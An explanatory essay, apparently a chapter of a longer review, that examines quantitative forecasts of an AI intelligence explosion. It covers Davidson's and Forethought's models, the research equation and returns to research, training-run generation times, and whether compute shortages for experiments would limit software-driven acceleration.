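Nobody has measured how much computation AGI requires, so we can't work out from the faster trends how far away it is. Davidson's model counts computation in terms of 2020 algorithms, so Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP has to be adjusted for five years of software progress. At Davidson's rate of progress, it is worth about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 4.5-month doubling had held throughout, it would be worth about 10³⁰. The lower requirement for AGI, 10³¹, is 25,000 times the first figure and ten times the second. The higher requirement, 10³⁶, is at least a million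 times either figure. So anyone who thinks AGI is close should use something like the right-hand column of the table, or an even shorter forecast.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson's model lets AI improve both software and chips, but those improvements don't arrive equally fast. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and produces better training data. In the chip-design loop, AI takes on the research done by companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build and run the chip factories.

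| Loop | Main delay in one trip round | Chance it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

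The probabilities are Forethought's rough judgements and leave out regulation and conflict. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so this loop needs only a little technical progress to speed up over time. Progress in algorithms may not speed up, because the difficulty of finding better ones may grow faster than the number of AI researchers.

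Suppose that each trip round any loop doubled effective compute, and that a trip took three months for software, nine months for chip design and three years for chip production. After three years, the software loop would have multiplied effective compute by about 4,000 (twelve doublings), the design loop by 16 and the production loop by 2. Software would dominate a short takeoff even if AI automated all three kinds of work on the same day. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because that research happens entirely on computers and AI companies have complete access to their own methods.

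The delays could shrink. Developers can fine-tune an existing model in days or weeks instead of training a new one, and AI might find faster ways to build factories. Better chip designs also don't always need a new factory. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Computing power per chip rose by around 20% within a quarter, although the design work had started long before.

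Takeoff could come in stages if the software loop runs out of easy gains. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improvements very quickly raise effective compute about a thousandfold, then slow down, and further progress depends on chips.

### Factories, memory and power

An advanced AI chip combines three things that come from different production lines: logic dies, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the parts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

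Those percentages show that memory and packaging would limit a sudden rush for chips. AI companies could in principle outbid the makers of phones and laptops and get about eight times as much advanced logic from existing factories. They could get at most about 11% more memory and packaging that way, because they already buy nearly all of the supply. Any larger increase needs new production lines. For a chip that requires a new fabrication plant, Davidson allowed 2.5 years between design and commercial release. Making enough of those chips to matter takes months or years more.

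The finished chips then need buildings and electricity. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by Nesov, puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and says it could plausibly pass 4 a year later. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nesov also discusses Anthropic reaching 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. These are one forum commenter's guesses, partly based on published contracts, but they imply that a leading developer's data centres and power supply grow two- or threefold a year at best. Chip production grows at a similar rate, so if one shortage were relieved, another would soon limit growth.

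A single company can increase its computing power faster than the industry as a whole by renting chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. SpaceX already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting every AI chip in the world would have increased OpenAI's compute seven- to tenfold without a new factory or power station. No company could do that, because other users can pay for chips too. Doubling or tripling in a few months is much more plausible, though developers can use this advantage only once.

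### How many researchers the chips could run

Davidson worried that a cheaply trained AGI might leave a developer with too few copies. Estimates based on real chips suggest that it wouldn't. GovAI starts from the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's inference compute can generate, which is about 10 trillion a day. In tests on AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens during runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, then

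10 trillion ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

GovAI allows for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

GovAI's method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and devoted about 44% of them to inference. It combined two ways of counting the tokens in a day's work. At the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, a worker would use about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI could deploy nearly 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match eight hours of human work on software tasks, which lowers the estimate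 to between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older method, dividing the compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000.

Even 100,000 automated researchers would be around ten times the total staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000. A fully automated workforce would also grow without new chips. GovAI expects it to expand a hundredfold over months or years if efficiency keeps improving at the current pace.

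Those are the figures if every inference chip does research, but the same chips currently serve customers. Splitting them changes GovAI's estimate as follows:

| Share of inference compute used for research | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |

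A developer that serves customers therefore gives up most of its potential automated researchers, but still has more researchers than it has ever employed. It could multiply its automated workforce tenfold in a day, without new hardware, by turning most of its customers away. It would then lose revenue that helps pay for next year's chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than supply, so that loss is growing. A company might accept it if it expected to reach superintelligence in six months, but could not if it expected to need five years.

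Twenty million AI researchers would do less than twenty million times the work of one, because they would duplicate one another's efforts and some research steps have to follow others. Faster thinking helps more with those sequential steps than extra copies do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute, so each could do a year's thinking in about a week. The copies would still need chips for experiments. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 620,000 H100-equivalents left over for training and experiments, or one for every 32 of GovAI's 20 million researchers.

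### What binds within months, and what binds over years

If the world's stock of AI chips grows at the same rate as sales, 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about a quarter in three months, by a little under 60% in six, and almost sixteenfold in three years. In a takeoff lasting a few months, developers would have to use chips that already existed or were nearly finished. They would be limited by how many of those chips they could rent, how they divided them between customers, experiments and AI researchers, and the roughly three months that a new training run takes.

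Limits on packaging, memory, electricity and data centre construction start to matter over periods of a year or more, and new fabrication plants take the longest to build. These limits could easily lengthen Davidson's three-year median for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%. They would have little effect on his forecast of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, because that step depends on software and on chips already in place.

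Likewise, if Davidson is right about that last year, blocking new chip factories after AGI arrived would barely delay superintelligence. Blocking them several years earlier would leave developers with fewer chips when AGI arrived. A cap on the use of existing chips could take effect at once.

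## Whether better software alone could produce an explosion: the Forethought model

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement is harder to find. The software loop could therefore either speed up or die away.

Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an imaginary developer whose progress consists of writing research papers. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, the total time stays under eight months, however many doublings there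 are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that describes this contest in the economy as a whole. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

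A is the efficiency of the software, so A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. The other terms are:

- L is research labour, or the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and are harder to coordinate.
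- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the team's percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

A fixed team of people makes slower and slower percentage progress. Full automation changes this, because better software then adds researchers. If C is the compute that runs them, then L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

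dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The model keeps C fixed, so only A changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate of A rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.

Most researchers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Ord uses r for a different number, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

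Suppose those are the true values, and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each doubling of A provides twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while harder ideas multiply it by 0.76. The net effect is a growth rate 1.15 times as high, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. In months, the doublings take

6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + 4.0 + 3.4 + 3.0 + … = 46

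In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must limit progress before then. The early part of the curve may still be a good guide. The first five doublings take 23 months, and the next five take 12.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would be 1.5 and all the doublings together would take seven and a half years. If λ were 1 and β were two-thirds, r would still be 1.5, but the doublings would take less than two and a half years.

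This model includes growth in the number of AI researchers but leaves out gains in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something like a lower bound, since developers can also make AI more intelligent. To include intelligence, modellers have to decide how many extra researchers a smarter one is worth. GovAI assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but calls that assumption potentially questionable.

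### What the history of research implies about r

Researchers can estimate r before automation. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months and research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

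Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of r that Epoch AI had made from past research. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Eth and Davidson thought r might be between 1 and 4 for AI software, because these figures leave out many kinds of improvement. They then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, mainly because past researchers had more and more hardware to experiment with.

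Ho and Whitfill published newer estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest value, 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extended below 1.

GovAI used these results to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as doublings of training efficiency do now, progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

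The timing depends heavily on a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say their data can't determine λ and β separately, but hope their ratio is more reliable. If we keep GovAI's ratio but lower λ to 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes 37 months instead of 17. It also requires software to become almost a million times as efficient, compared with about 360 times in GovAI's version, so progress would be more likely to hit a limit first. On the other hand, GovAI's calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate speed-up when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people.

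The ratio isn't very secure either. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers, but ideas spread between fields. For example, the "residual connections" in language models owe much to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume steady progress. GovAI adds that these estimates concern the efficiency of training AI, while the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends most directly on the efficiency of running them.

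Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. They put the yearly growth rate at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, all on a logarithmic scale. Compute took about two-thirds of research spending. If we weight the two inputs accordingly, r comes to

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below the threshold. If experiment compute stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would cut all their estimates to a third of their size, well below 1.

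The equation may also fail at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It has no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so under it, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly.

But progress can be very fast even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the fifth takes 100 days, yet software still becomes 32 times as efficient in 300 days. Progress that keeps slowing could still take AI far beyond human researchers if it starts fast enough.

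### Three years of progress in one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combined r with the size of the initial jump and the room left for improvement. Their simulation starts when AI research is fully automated, which could happen before AGI. At that point, a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses to check safety, understand what is happening or assess legal risks.

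They ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs and got these rough probabilities:

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

A year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years means a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute. Since compute stays fixed in the simulation, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the usual rate.

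They also describe what six years of overall progress might look like, using a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A developer might go from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million, thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as the best expert surpasses a typical one. That would plausibly be superintelligence, though three years of progress might not be enough to reach it.

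Davidson and Houlden expected automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same 900-fold increase in labour gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10. When the researchers estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments, their estimates implied 28. The research equation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because they expected earlier AI systems to have already found many of the easiest improvements.

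They arrived at r by starting from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and adjusting it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
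| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between its final value and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

The room for improvement is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation they estimate a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. AI could therefore become roughly 10,000 times as efficient just by learning as well as people do, though they allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to 1 million times.

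AI might then learn more efficiently than people. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one each second. Today's language models learn best from about 20 pieces of data per connection, so by that standard the brain has far too little experience for its size. Davidson and Houlden guess that correcting this could bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. They also guess at gains of 3 to 300 times from better data, 3 to 30 times from a better learning algorithm, and smaller amounts from several other factors. Multiplying the highest guesses gives a gain of 10¹⁴ times over the brain, which they lowered to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extreme. In total, they estimate that software could improve 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times before reaching its limit.

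In a typical run, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. An eightfold increase in the speed of software progress is worth four years of overall progress in a year, even if there is no further acceleration. When r starts at 1.2, little further acceleration follows, because the model makes r fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. The 60% figure therefore depends mostly on how much 900 times as much labour would speed up progress at the start. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires both a high r and a very distant limit.

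Critics object that such a detailed formal model makes guesses look like measurements. They ask why a better learning algorithm should be at most 30 times as efficient as the brain's, when no known physical limit rules out 300 times or 3 million times. Davidson agrees that the room for improvement is especially uncertain, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The paper also includes a warning that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Davidson still thinks the model is useful because other people can see what follows from his guesses and substitute their own.

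The objection weakens the ten-year forecast more than the three-year one. When Davidson raised the maximum gain over the brain from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before it can automate all of it. Because this version starts earlier, it uses higher values for r and for the room for improvement, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

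### Why generation time matters

The worked example fits infinitely many doublings into 46 months, which is possible only if the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. In practice, a developer has to find improvements, build them into a new system, and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

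He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any particular date. On a graph, growth that does reach infinity approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The hundredth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the tenth. The doubling times roughly follow the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no finite total, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. Ord thinks AI research could follow this equation if each researcher became a little more productive as the number of researchers grew.

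Only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves this way, but when Ord divides progress into separate generations, this kind of growth becomes the normal case. Progress can approach a vertical asymptote only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. The improvement in each generation can be small, as long as the improvements add up without limit. Generation times must shrink because slope is rise divided by run, and a finite rise can produce an infinite slope only if the run shrinks to zero.

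Suppose that each generation in the worked example doubles software efficiency and that no generation can take less than three months. The doublings shorten from six months to three over the first five generations, then stay at three months. From then on, growth is only exponential, although software still becomes 16 times as efficient every year.

| Total gain in software efficiency | Time with no floor | Time with a three-month floor |
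|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 23 months | 23 months |
| About a thousandfold | 35 months | 38 months |
| About a millionfold | 43 months | 68 months |
| Infinite | 46 months | Never |

The floor removes the asymptote but barely affects the first three years. A three-month floor delays superintelligence by about three months if superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of AGI, and by about two years if it needs a million times as much as AGI.

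Growth is exponential here because each generation brings the same doubling. A larger research workforce might instead fit more progress into each generation. If three successive three-month generations multiplied software efficiency by 2, 4 and then 16, the doubling time would fall from three months to about three weeks, even though the generation time stayed the same. Growth would keep accelerating but still have no asymptote. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would bring the same proportional gain. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while machines take over from people, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

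Measurements may not show which path AI is on. A capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could keep speeding up like that forever without reaching an asymptote, even though it might seem to be heading for one. Whether growth ends in an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a value of r measured over a few years is only limited evidence. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times.

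He doesn't conclude that a software explosion would be manageable. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, a decade of progress at the old pace would take only a year.

### Training runs, and how to shorten them

Developers need about three months to train a new model from scratch, which is the clearest limit on how quickly one generation can follow another. If they had to do this for every generation, they could not produce a better successor every week, however many AI researchers they had.

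But developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson imagine that software becomes 30 times as efficient after a two-month training run. The developer could then make the next run a third as long and still give the new model ten times as much effective compute. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the minimum time between new models keeps falling.

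Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, as in the worked example. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the developer uses one doubling to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer, which would raise the total in the worked example from 46 months to 55.

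That calculation assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over more of the research. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much greater. A second Forethought calculation starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as today's, and gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
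|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training runs of 100 days make the explosion about three times as long, and runs of 30 days make it about twice as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to last less than ten months if training runs take three months when full automation begins, unless developers can make large gains without retraining.

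Besides fine-tuning an existing model, developers can give it better tools and instructions or find ways to run it more cheaply. Some of these changes take effect almost immediately. Ord doubts that such changes alone could sustain an explosion. For example, an AI system might repeatedly redesign the software tools around it, but he expects the improvements to run out soon if the underlying model never changes. GovAI says it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

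Shorter training runs also need suitable data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that software progress includes learning the same abilities from less data, so the loop doesn't need ever more data. It does need better data, and much of today's best data comes from human experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it.

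The three-month training run is partly a choice. Developers weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of chips and the better hardware they could get by waiting. If software efficiency doubled every few weeks, a model that took three months to train would be out of date before it was finished, so developers would have a strong reason to train for less time. How much shorter runs could get would depend partly on whether developers could split the work across enough chips at once. If they couldn't, retraining would slow the explosion by much more than 20%.

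## Whether experiments run short of computing power: Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Researchers need chips to test their ideas for better algorithms. If millions of AI researchers shared a fixed stock of chips, most would be waiting their turn. People who expect a software explosion answer that AI researchers would use the chips better, by designing cleverer experiments and stopping failing ones early. Sceptics reply that these savings would run out. They argue that the pace would then depend on how many experiments the chips can run, and that each improvement would take more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find.

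So the dispute is about how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution.

### The formula, and where its ceiling comes from

The usual formula combines research labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*, into a single quantity of research effort, *F*:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to the power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average, then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The weight on compute is γ (gamma). The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the same however much labour and compute there is. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

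Suppose that labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weights. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^−0.43 shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains:

F = (½)^(−1/0.43) ≈ 5

An infinite number of researchers would therefore make progress only five times as fast. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ grows without limit and effort has no ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which also has no ceiling. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort.

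| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 2 | 240 times | No limit |

The middle column uses the 900-fold increase in labour at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress in that year, which an elasticity of 0.7 would rule out. An elasticity of 0.8 would still allow their median initial jump of about eightfold, but later improvements could at most double that pace.

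Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the research equation to work out when software progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, returns to research effort (r) must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 if compute's weight, γ, is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

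But an elasticity just below 1 allows a lot of progress. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times today's pace, and software might reach its own limits before the shortage of chips mattered much.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Nobody had estimated this elasticity for AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies used far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. If they barely changed the mix, they probably need both in fixed proportions.

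Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gives fewer than thirty observations, each for one company in one year. They measured labour by total headcount, including product and office staff. For wages, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could and filled the gaps with figures from job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental prices as the price of compute.

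Their weakest measure is of research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of each company's estimated training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would affect the estimated elasticity only if the true fraction changed over time.

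Whitfill and Wu then analysed the data in two ways. In the raw-compute version, they measured all the computing power available for research. In the frontier-experiments version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
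| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that labour can easily replace compute. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates use the same companies, years and prices, so the data could mean either that chips impose no ceiling or that they impose the strictest one possible.

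Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. That description fits the 0.89 estimate less well, because it is on the other side of the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. The frontier-experiments result has a more basic problem, which is that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, because research compute is always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

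Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is correct. The raw-compute version has better data behind it, but if it described research properly, its result shouldn't change so much when they allow for the size of training runs.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold. Its researchers can run a hundred times as many experiments of the old size. But if a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of the largest run, they can run only as many as before.

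This matters even more in a software explosion. If experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run. In the substitution formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity. The condition for acceleration is then that r exceeds 1, even if the elasticity is 0.7.

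If each experiment must instead use a fixed share of the compute in a frontier run, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful by the same factor. The number of AI researchers grows while the number of experiments stays the same, so the ceiling applies in full.

Some evidence suggests that the size of experiments matters a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained older kinds of AI model with and without certain innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. A researcher who tested the scale-dependent changes in a single small experiment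 could easily have underrated them.

Yet Gundlach's team reached those figures by extrapolating from its own experiments to frontier scale, which is what AI researchers short of chips would try to do. The team already knew which innovations had succeeded, though, and extrapolating would be harder for researchers choosing among thousands of untested ideas.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, he explained why the objection doesn't convince him.

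He first questions whether estimates from the rest of the economy apply. These range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Economists typically make them using data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but a software explosion would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms find new ways of working that suit whichever input they have most of. Reorganising might take a factory decades but fast-thinking AI researchers only days or weeks.

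The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. More capable researchers could also look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools around an existing model, and only one such route has to work.

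Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he considers a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible and one below thirty times somewhat implausible. This argument influences his numbers most, and it rests on judgement. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says that differences within that range matter little at first but a lot once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But even with 900 times the labour, the formula gives 10 times today's pace at the bottom of his range and 30 times at the top. An explosion that takes a year at the slower pace could take a few months at the faster one.

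Davidson put the chance that a software explosion happens despite any shortage of compute at 10% to 40%. He defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, or about five years of progress at recent rates, within a year and without more hardware.

### What the past decade can tell us

The strongest challenge to a low elasticity came from a commenter on the forum version of Davidson's post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people doing frontier research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, labour should be very scarce by now and additional chips nearly worthless. Companies should also have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it got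 cheaper, but that share has risen.

Another commenter objected that the elasticity can't be inferred from quantities alone. Chips became so much cheaper relative to people that companies would have bought more of them per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. The test is whether the ratio of chips to researchers changed by more or less than their relative price, a comparison Whitfill and Wu later made.

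Davidson accepted the historical argument against a low elasticity for raw compute, but thought it was weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. He guessed that research labour had grown about a hundredfold in a decade, but only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, which is too small a change to make a low ceiling obvious.

The same difficulty weakens one of Davidson's own arguments, that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. A company can use half its training compute on 500 trial runs, each a thousandth of the size of the final model, whether that model costs $1 million or $100 million. So the number of such experiments at each leading company may hardly have fallen. The past decade is good evidence that researchers can make use of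 very different amounts of raw compute, but it is little evidence about whether they could manage with fewer large experiments.

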